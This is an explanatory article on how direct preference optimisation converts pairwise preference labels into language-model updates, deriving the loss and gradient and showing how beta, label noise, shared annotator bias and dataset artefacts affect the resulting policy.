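# How direct preference optimisation turns preference labels into policy updates, and how faithfully it passes on what the labels contain

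## Preference labels, reward models and the reference policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had until then used to train models on such comparisons.

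A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Throughout training, DPO compares the policy with a frozen model called the reference policy. This is usually a copy of the model from the start of DPO, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has trained it to imitate given responses.

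### What a preference label records

*Shape model behavior*, a short online lesson for developers, includes a simple example of a preference pair. The prompt asks for one risk of releasing a new version of some software. The chosen response names an untested update path from version 1.0. The rejected response begins "Everything looks great!" and then gives five unrelated ideas.

The label on this pair is a single bit recording that the update-path response won. That response is specific, answers the question and stops, but it is also sober in tone, contains a number and has no exclamation mark. The label is equally consistent with any of these properties having decided the choice. Whoever wrote the pair meant it to teach focus and evidence, but the data does not include that intention. Only other pairs can narrow down which properties matter. If specific responses win across a thousand pairs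 whether they are long or short, length stops predicting the winner, but if the specific responses are also the longer ones, the labels cannot distinguish a preference for specificity from one for length. The lesson itself includes a warning that a chosen response which is merely longer teaches an accidental preference for length.

The label also omits how much better the chosen answer was judged to be, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a drawback of pairwise comparison. The researcher Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

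### Log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model

One label is a bare win, but many labels on similar comparisons give a frequency, and the theory of DPO concerns frequencies. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on the subject, sets two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Readers will not all agree. Suppose 73 out of 100 pick the first poem. The odds in its favour are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is about 1:

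log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An even split has log-odds of 0, and a poem that usually loses has negative log-odds. The logistic function, written σ, converts log-odds back into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

So σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is about 0.73 and σ(2) about 0.88.

The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about where such frequencies come from. It gives every response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), its reward, and sets the log-odds of preferring one response equal to the difference between the two rewards:

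P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

A reward lead of 1 thus means 73% agreement. Predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Real readers can violate the model's assumption. If poem A beats poem B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can represent their choices.

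### The two-stage method

RLHF in its standard form fits the rewards first and changes the language model afterwards. Developers begin with an SFT model, sample pairs of responses from it and ask people which they prefer. They then train an explicit reward model, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. For each pair the loss is

−ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. With the goldfish poems, 73 labels pull the difference up and 27 pull it down, and the average loss is lowest when the difference is about 1. Fitted in this way, and with enough data and a flexible enough model, the reward model reproduces the frequencies in the labels. It has no access to anything behind them.

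OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. According to *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a set of university lecture notes, about 40 contractors wrote ideal responses to about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine candidate responses for each of about 33,000 more. Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model rather than people scoring the responses.

In that stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards the responses with high scores. Left to itself this process would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

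KL(π ‖ πref) = average of ln( π(y | x) / πref(y | x) ) over responses y drawn from π

Here π is the policy and πref the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy moves to 73% and 27%, the divergence is about 0.11; at 90% and 10% it is about 0.37. The whole objective is then to maximise

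average reward − β × KL(π ‖ πref)

where the setting beta (β) fixes the price of moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It holds the policy to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

### What DPO replaced, and where it stands in 2026

The two-stage method works, but it means training several models and generating text throughout the reinforcement learning, and it is often unstable. DPO keeps the KL-penalised objective and the Bradley-Terry assumption and dispenses with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. An algebraic substitution lets the policy and the reference policy together play the part of the reward model, which leaves a single loss to minimise over a fixed set of pairs. The quantity that takes the place of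 the explicit score is the implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × ln( π(y | x) / πref(y | x) )

The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the margin.

In his textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert dates the spread of DPO from October 2023, when Zephyr-β appeared. Developers had needed some months to find the right data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B later used DPO too. In Interconnects' 2026 podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers observes that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, as large-scale reinforcement learning took over and preferences entered, if at all, through the reward. Lambert guesses that DPO helps most when a model is trained on the outputs of many other models, because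 it smooths the rough edges, and that it helps less with cleaner recipes. In *Lecture 6*, he therefore rates it as a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

DPO remains in regular use among open models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swiss models, released with all their data and code, that go through DPO after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The 70-billion-parameter model first trains on a fixed set of 245,898 pairs (offline DPO). It then trains on pairs that the current policy writes during training and that an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human annotator, scores (online DPO). The two stages together raised its average on the developers' benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.2%. The 8-billion-parameter model went through online DPO alone. In a side experiment that suggests why, both methods started from the SFT model,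 and offline DPO left the score on one instruction-following test at about 80%, while online DPO raised it to 86%. *Limite 1B* (2026), a small model from November, went through one pass of offline DPO before reinforcement learning. Ai2's *AstaBrief-8B*, which writes cited reports from scientific literature, was trained from its base model with only SFT and offline DPO.

### What labels can contain

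Preference labels contain more than one kind of information, and DPO receives it already mixed. The intended part is the quality signal. For example, the update-path response won because it was more useful to the person asking.

Another part is label noise, meaning labels that flip at random regardless of the responses' properties, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. Noise weakens a preference but does not reverse it. If one label in ten flips, 73% agreement becomes about 68%, and the log-odds shrink from 1 to about 0.77. Collecting more labels at the same error rate estimates the weakened figure more precisely but does not restore the original.

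When most annotators favour some attribute unrelated to quality, such as length or a confident tone, their errors all point the same way and do not average out. More labels only make this shared bias easier to learn. LLM judges make the problem worse because a single judge applies the same biases to every pair, and Lambert reports that most of the popular preference datasets now rely on such judges. He cites GPT-4's known bias towards long responses and text resembling its own. Ai2 had two judges, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, compare each pair of reports for AstaBrief-8B and kept only the pairs on which they agreed. This filter should remove much of the noise and any bias peculiar to one judge, but not a bias that both share. Ai2 also checked the judges against human preferences and found 95% agreement, which is reassuring about quality but is weaker evidence about biases that people and judges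 share.

Annotators can also disagree for good reasons, rather than because of noise or bias. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard DPO assumes annotators share the same preferences. When they don't, the trained policy leans towards the majority.

Finally, a dataset can contain artefacts, which are regular differences between chosen and rejected responses that come from how the data was built. In part of the data for Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, the chosen response is the one written by the larger of two models, and nobody compared the two responses. Apertus 1.5 is a less obvious case. For its offline pairs, Xu and colleagues generated responses with 24 models of between 0.5 billion and 675 billion parameters, had a judge score each response, and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring.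 The chosen responses probably come mostly from large models and the rejected ones from small models. If so, any habit of phrasing or layout that varies with model size will distinguish chosen from rejected responses, even if it did not influence the judge.

These categories describe causes, which do not enter the training loss. If longer responses tend to win, the data look the same whether the length helped the reader, merely appealed to the annotator, or was typical of the larger model's responses.

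### Two meanings of "faithful"

Unintended content of this sort does reach working models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the preference data for Olmo 3 and traced part of a rise in compliance with harmful requests to pairs whose chosen response favoured complying (Ai2, 2026). Its researchers describe a preference dataset as a program for the model whose instructions "cannot be naively inspected, understood, and debugged". Anyone who has both the policy and the reference policy can compute the implicit reward of any response, so the lecture notes that give the InstructGPT figures are only partly right that DPO leaves no reward model to audit. It is harder to say what a faithful result would look like.

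Suppose annotators choose the shorter of two otherwise equal responses 73% of the time. DPO could be faithful to their labels in two senses. The implicit reward could reproduce the label frequencies, which requires a margin of 1 in favour of the shorter response, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Or the model's behaviour could shift by the same amount, so that a model that used to write the short and long versions equally often now writes the short one 73% of the time.

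The definition of the implicit reward shows that these are different demands. Xu and colleagues set beta to 0.1 in their online stage. At that value, a margin of 1 requires the log-odds between the two responses to move by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If a policy's implicit reward matched the annotators exactly and it could choose only between these two responses, it would almost never write the longer one. In practice it can write countless others, many of them unlike anything in the training pairs, so even a perfectly reproduced margin does not determine what the model will write.

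A model can be faithful in either sense without learning what the annotators intended. For example, they may have picked the shorter responses because those happened to contain fewer mistakes. A model could then learn to favour shorter responses exactly as often as the annotators did, without learning to favour responses with fewer mistakes.

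## Deriving the DPO loss from the Bradley-Terry model

The derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective and ends with a loss that contains no explicit reward model. It first finds a formula for the best policy under a given reward, then rearranges it to give the reward in terms of the policy, and finally substitutes that reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues give the proofs, and Lambert works through the algebra line by line in his lecture slides.

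### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x and suppose that every response y to it has a known reward r(x, y). The task is to find the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ πref)

The KL divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π, so both parts fit under one average:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / πref(y | x) )

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which policy attains it:

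minimise the average of ln( π(y | x) / πref(y | x) ) − r(x, y) / β

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the first logarithm:

minimise the average of ln( π(y | x) / [ πref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) ] )

This has almost the form of a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in square brackets, which is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. The bracketed values do not sum to 1 over all responses, however, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, the partition function Z(x), makes them one:

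Z(x) = sum over all y of πref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

π*(y | x) = πref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z(x). The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and beta, so changing the policy affects only the KL divergence. By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

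In words, the optimum takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here is an example with three possible responses and a beta of 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
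| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.79, which is Z(x). Under the Bradley-Terry model, B beats A in 73% of comparisons, yet B's probability falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29, because C gains so much. Rewards fix the ratios between the responses' probabilities, but how any one probability changes depends on all the other responses.

This formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues cite work for it going back to 2007. It is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the number of possible responses is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which gives about 10^470 possible sequences of 100 tokens. Reinforcement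 learning avoids the sum by sampling responses and moving towards the optimum in small steps.

### From the reward to the loss

DPO avoids the sum in a different way. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / πref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then how much it raises or lowers each response's probability relative to the reference policy determines that reward, up to a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term still contains the intractable sum.

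The Bradley-Terry model, though, uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and subtracts out:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β ln( π*(y₁ | x) / πref(y₁ | x) ) − β ln( π*(y₂ | x) / πref(y₂ | x) ) )

If annotators compared a response to one prompt with a response to another, two different values of Z would remain, and the method would not work.

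The equation describes the optimal policy for the annotators' reward, which nobody has. DPO puts the policy in training, πθ, in its place and adjusts πθ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one preference pair the loss is

−ln σ( β ln( πθ(chosen | x) / πref(chosen | x) ) − β ln( πθ(rejected | x) / πref(rejected | x) ) )

or simply −ln σ(margin), and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is the loss of an explicit reward model with the implicit reward in place of the score. Because the best policy for that reward is already known, fitting the reward also produces the policy.

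Computing the loss on a pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models. The reference policy is frozen, so its two log-probabilities never change, and Lambert notes that computing them in advance cuts peak memory use by about half. When training begins with the policy equal to the reference, every margin is 0 and the loss on every pair is ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the label.

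### Reward equivalence classes

It may look as though DPO has thrown away part of the reward by dropping β ln Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues answer this worry by sorting rewards into equivalence classes. Two reward functions belong to the same class if, for each prompt, they differ by the same amount on every response:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three responses in the table are thus equivalent to rewards of 10, 11 and 12. Two short lemmas show that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Preferences depend only on differences between rewards, which don't change when f(x) is added to every response's reward. Adding f(x) does multiply every response's weight in the optimal policy by exp(f(x)/β), but the rescaling divides that factor out.

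Theorem 1 of their paper states that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β ln(π/πref) for some policy π, if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Subtracting β ln Z(x) from any member of the class produces that reward, which proves the theorem. In the table, ln Z(x) is 1.03, and subtracting it from the rewards 0, 1 and 2 gives the implicit rewards in the last column. Starting from 10, 11 and 12 gives the same three numbers, because ln Z(x) is then 11.03.

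Each class also contains only one such reward. Suppose two policies π and π′ had implicit rewards that differed by f(x). Then π′ would equal π multiplied by exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Each policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so the factor must be 1 and f(x) must be 0.

Fixing the prompt-only term therefore amounts to choosing a zero point for each prompt. This discards information about whether the responses to a prompt are good or bad overall, which comparisons within a prompt never contained. An explicit reward model leaves the same choice open, and developers commonly make it by shifting the scores to average zero. Because each prompt has its own zero point, implicit rewards are not comparable across prompts. A response with an implicit reward of 0.97 for one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with −0.03 for another.

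### What the exact optimum takes from the labels

Suppose annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with frequency p, and let m be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. Over many labels, the average loss on this comparison is

−p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−m)

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, write the loss for a whole dataset as a sum of such terms, each weighted by the number of times the pair appears. Raising m lowers the first part and raises the second. The slope of the total is σ(m) − p, so the minimum lies where σ(m) = p, which means

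m = ln( p / (1 − p) )

At the exact optimum, the difference in implicit reward between two responses equals the log-odds of the labels, so a 73% preference gives a difference of about 1 whatever caused it. It follows mathematically, subject to the conditions set out below, that the implicit reward learned by DPO reflects whatever regularity the labels contain.

The policy's behaviour follows from the same equation. Dividing by beta and moving the reference policy to the other side gives

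π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = πref(y₁ | x) / πref(y₂ | x) × exp( log-odds of the labels / β )

so the policy's odds are the reference odds multiplied by the label odds raised to the power 1/β. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with annotators choosing one of them 73% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. At that value the odds become exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, and between the two responses the policy writes the favoured one with probability 0.88. At their default of 0.1, the probability is 0.99995. Other levels of agreement give the following probabilities:

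| Share of labels for the favoured response | Difference in implicit reward | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.99999 |

When beta is below 1, a policy whose implicit reward matches the labels exactly favours the preferred response more strongly than the annotators do. A sample of a hundred labels could not reliably distinguish a 55% preference from an even split, yet at a beta of 0.1 the optimal policy produces the preferred response 88% of the time. Random label noise does little to reduce this effect. Even if one label in ten is flipped, the policy still produces a response that 73% of annotators prefer with probability 0.9996.

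The same calculation applies to whole groups of responses. If every short response has a reward exactly 1 higher than every long one, the odds of writing a short response rather than a long one rise by a factor of exp(1/β), however many responses of each kind there are. When β is small, this factor is large, so a mild preference for an attribute can lead the policy to produce it almost every time.

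Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, express the optimal policy in terms of the labels instead of a reward. Each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(a/β) and then normalised, where a is the response's average log-odds of beating the opponents sampled for it. When labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, this holds for both RLHF and DPO, so the amplification of preferences comes from the objective they share.

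Xiao and colleagues regard this amplification as a flaw in RLHF. They show that even with a perfect reward model, the policy matches the label shares only if beta is 1 and the reference policy is uniform, and that in extreme cases minority preferences almost disappear. Rafailov and colleagues would want some amplification. In their example, a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not repeat it in half its answers. Whether amplification is desirable depends on what the labels record. It helps if the majority is usually right about which answer is correct, but it also magnifies a mere preference for long answers, because the formula applies the same exponent in both cases.

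Removing the amplification can make a model's text worse. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across responses, chosen so that the optimum matches the label shares exactly. With this bonus, OPT-1.3B produced barely readable text. Its perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, was about 2,344, compared with 7 under the KL penalty. The damage was much smaller on Llama-2-7B (7.2 compared with 5.5). To fix this, they applied the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, so the result depends on that policy again.

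The example of two equally likely responses is also unusual. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt, Llama-2-7B often assigned one a far higher probability than the other. They suspect this is due to differences in length, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. The starting odds can outweigh the labels. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 20 to 1 and the labels favour the chosen one 73% of the time, then at a beta of 0.5 the optimal policy still writes the rejected response more often, giving the chosen one only 27% of the probability the two share. The reward difference is exactly right, even though the model's behaviour goes against the majority. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) centre their critique of DPO on this possibility in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*.

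### Conditions for an exact result

These equalities hold only if training reaches the lowest possible loss. They also require a sufficiently flexible policy, enough labels, comparisons that cover the responses, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

**The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution.** It treats the policy as a table with a separately adjustable probability for each response to each prompt. A neural network has far fewer parameters than the table has entries, so changing one response's probability also changes others. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then selects, from the implicit rewards the network can express, the one whose predictions are closest to the label frequencies, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often. If the network can express the annotators' reward, DPO recovers it exactly, along with the policy that RLHF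 would have found. Otherwise, the learned reward depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

The result depends on having enough labels to estimate frequencies, but preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, so a frequency can emerge only across pairs that the model treats as similar. Small samples can be badly misleading. If the true preference is 80%, three annotators will all choose the favoured response about half the time, and their labels alone would look like a unanimous preference, which no finite margin can match. Yang and colleagues note that the error in an estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. When DPO converts the log-odds into a policy, it divides any remaining error by beta, just as it divides the preference.

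**The compared pairs must cover the responses.** If annotators compare only A and B from the first table, the loss fixes the ratio between those two probabilities, but the policy could give C a probability of 1% or 99% without changing the loss. More generally, a lemma in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that DPO determines probability ratios among the responses that the data covers, and that its solution can be arbitrary elsewhere. The comparisons must also connect the responses to each other. Labels on A against B and on C against D do not determine the ratio between the probabilities of A and C.

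Gaps in the preference data do the most harm where the best responses are missing, because, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) explains, the loss then has no direct signal to make them more likely. RLHF is less exposed to one form of this problem because it computes the KL penalty on responses the policy generates, which discourages the policy from moving to text the reference policy would never produce. DPO evaluates its loss only on the fixed pairs, and *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a three-response example to show that DPO has no comparable guarantee when coverage is incomplete.

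Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, but prefer A to C only 60% of the time. Given the first two figures, the Bradley-Terry model requires the third to be 88%, so no set of rewards fits all three. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best compromise predicts 61%, 61% and 72%, and none of the reward margins equals the log-odds of its labels. An explicit reward model trained on the same labels would reach the same compromise. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that DPO and RLHF can share an optimum even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. When they do, both depart from the labels in the same way.

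Rafailov and colleagues tested the shared objective in an experiment with a known reward. They trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using an existing sentiment classifier as the reward. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations, formed all six possible pairs, and labelled the more positive continuation in each pair as chosen. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO could use the true reward. This is good evidence that minimising the DPO loss is an effective way to optimise the objective it was derived from. The experiment does not test whether margins match label log-odds, because the classifier's scores determined every label. Each label frequency was therefore 0% or 100%, for which the exact margin is infinite.

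## What the gradient takes from the labels and the reference policy

With unlimited labels and a perfectly flexible model, training would end at the exact optimum. A real model gets part of the way there through many small changes to its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each change is computed from the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction.

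### Deriving the gradient

For one preference pair the loss is −ln σ(m), where m is the margin. The chain rule splits its gradient into two factors: the slope of the loss as the margin changes, and the gradient of the margin as the parameters change. The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), and 1 − σ(m) equals σ(−m), so the first factor is

slope of −ln σ(m) = −σ(m) σ(−m) / σ(m) = −σ(−m)

For the second factor, write out the margin, leaving the prompt implicit:

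m = β [ ln πθ(chosen) − ln πref(chosen) − ln πθ(rejected) + ln πref(rejected) ]

The reference policy is frozen, so its two terms are constants and vanish when we differentiate. With ∇ standing for "gradient of",

∇m = β [ ∇ ln πθ(chosen) − ∇ ln πθ(rejected) ]

Multiplying the factors gives the result that Rafailov and colleagues state and Lambert derives in the same way:

∇loss = −β × σ(−m) × [ ∇ ln πθ(chosen) − ∇ ln πθ(rejected) ]

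Training moves against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign, so the step is in the direction that raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The size of the step depends on beta and the weight σ(−m). Only the difference between the two log-probabilities has to rise, so the chosen response can become less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

### A sign from the label, a weight from the two models

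Rewriting the update without the words "chosen" and "rejected" isolates the label's contribution. Call the two responses 1 and 2, let m be the margin of response 1 over response 2, and let d be the gradient of response 1's log-probability minus that of response 2's. If response 1 won, the step goes along d with weight 1 − σ(m). If it lost, the step goes the opposite way with weight σ(m). One formula covers both cases:

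step = learning rate × β × ( label − σ(m) ) × d

The label is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and σ(m) is the predicted probability of a win under the current implicit reward. The learning rate is a small constant that scales each step.

The label decides only whether the step follows d or reverses it. Everything in d comes from the text of the two responses and the current state of the network. An annotator who picks response 1 for its evidence therefore produces the same update as one who picks it for its length. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) write in *BA-DPO* that preference optimisation "cannot discern why a label was assigned".

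Swapping a label also changes the weight, unless the margin is 0. But the two possible steps always differ by the same multiple of d, because σ(m) and 1 − σ(m) add up to 1. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) states this as a lemma for log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, plus a term shared by all responses to the prompt. In these policies d never changes, so anyone can calculate the effect of a flipped label before training begins. In a neural network d changes with the parameters, so the result holds only one step at a time.

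The reference policy enters the gradient only through the margin, not through d, so it can change the length of a step but not its direction. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) call it a "data weight adjuster" in *Pre-DPO*. A pair's weight is above one half when the reference policy favours the chosen response more strongly than the current policy does, and below one half when the reference policy favours it less strongly.

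They used this by running DPO twice. The second run also started from the original model, but its reference policy was the model trained in the first run. A pair that ended the first run with a margin of 2 then starts the second with a weight of 0.88, and one that ended at −2 starts with 0.12. On versions of two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, the change raised win rates on two benchmarks by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Part of the gain may not come from the weights, because changing the reference policy also changes the optimum.

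Lambert remarks that DPO gives every pair equal weight, which is true of the labels. The gradient does weight pairs unequally, but those weights come from the policy and the reference model, not from the annotators.

### The first update

Since training usually starts from the reference policy, with every margin at 0, every weight is at first σ(0), or one half. The first step is simply

learning rate × β/2 × average of the chosen-minus-rejected directions

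Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, illustrate what such a difference contains with a small programming task: return the largest number in a list. The chosen response returns max(xs). One rejected response returns min(xs). Another returns max(0, max(xs)), which fails when every number is negative. They describe each response by two features:

| Response | Picks the maximum (1) or the minimum (−1) | Adds a lower bound of zero |
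|---|---|---|
| Chosen: max(xs) | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected: min(xs) | −1 | 0 |
| Rejected: max(0, max(xs)) | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the first rejected response's features from the chosen one's gives (2, 0), so that pair pushes the model towards picking the maximum. Subtracting the second's gives (0, −1), which pushes the model away from the zero bound. The second pair doesn't push the model towards or away from picking the maximum, because both responses pick it and the shared feature cancels.

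Suppose the chosen function also opens with a comment and the rejected ones do not. A third column would hold a difference of 1 in both pairs, and the differences would add up to (2, −1, 2). The first update would then push towards writing comments as strongly as towards picking the maximum, and twice as strongly as against the zero bound. Comments have nothing to do with correctness, but the update favours them because the difference has the same sign in both pairs.

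### How the weights change during training

Take the default beta of 0.1. Suppose that training has made a chosen response about 7.4 times as probable as it is under the reference policy, a log-ratio of +2, and a rejected response about one-twentieth as probable, a log-ratio of −3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the weight is σ(−0.5), or 0.38. The pair still pushes in its original direction, with about three-quarters of its initial force. Other cases work out as follows:

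| Chosen log-ratio minus rejected log-ratio | Margin | Weight | Weight with the label swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The pair in the first row, which the implicit reward ranks against its label, has more than twice the weight of the pair with a margin of 0.5. This helps when the label is right, because training then concentrates on what the model has not yet learned, but it does harm when the label is wrong. For example, if a model has learned from many pairs to favour accurate answers, with a typical margin of 3, a correctly labelled pair of this kind has a weight of 0.05. A similar pair on which an annotator clicked the wrong button has a weight of 0.95, so that one mistake carries as much weight as about 20 correct labels.

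*FocalPO* (2025) changes the loss for this reason, giving the most weight to pairs with margins near zero and less to pairs that the model ranks firmly against their labels. This also reduces the weight of valid corrections, because nothing in the gradient distinguishes a mislabelled pair from a correctly labelled one that the model still ranks wrongly.

Beta affects the weights as well as the overall scale. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the first update by five. For the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3, though, the margin grows to 2.5 and the weight falls to 0.08, so beta times the weight stays at 0.038. For the contradicted pair in the first row of the table, the same product rises from 0.09 to 0.5. This increases the contradicted pair's influence on the update from about twice the other pair's to 13 times. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same double effect for a related loss. In practice,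 the relative weights matter more than the scale. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which largely cancels any constant factor.

The 2023 paper also includes an early test of training without the weight. Rafailov and colleagues raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones with a constant weight, which is called unlikelihood training. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. They left this baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was generally meaningless. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training with a constant weight can keep lowering a rejected response's log-probability indefinitely, which also damages the model's other output.

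The reference policy appears in the gradient only through the weight, so removing the weight removes both, and we cannot tell from this baseline which of the two was essential. The later method SimPO (2024) has no reference policy but keeps a weight that shrinks as the policy comes to favour the chosen response. According to Pan and colleagues, it can outperform DPO but is less robust. The shrinking weight therefore seems to be the more important safeguard.

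### Why random flips cancel and regularities add up

If each label flips at random with probability e, the expected first update is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times the update from clean labels, because all pairs have equal weight in that update and flipping a label reverses its pair's contribution. The expected update keeps 80% of its size if one label in ten flips, and 20% if four in ten flip. Its direction stays the same for any e below one half.

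A bias shared across many labels survives averaging, unlike random noise. Suppose each of 10,000 pairs pushes the model towards length by one unit if the chosen response is the longer one, and away from it by one unit otherwise. If length has no relation to the labels, the pushes cancel, apart from a chance imbalance of around 100 units. If the chosen response is longer in 55% of pairs, the net push is 5,500 − 4,500 = 1,000 units. Flipping a tenth of the labels at random reduces it to 800, still eight times the typical chance imbalance. With a hundred times as many pairs, the net push would grow a hundredfold and the chance imbalance only tenfold.

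Pushes can add up in this way only if an update on one pair changes the probabilities of responses in other pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* by taking one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen response became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more probable, although it was not in the training data.

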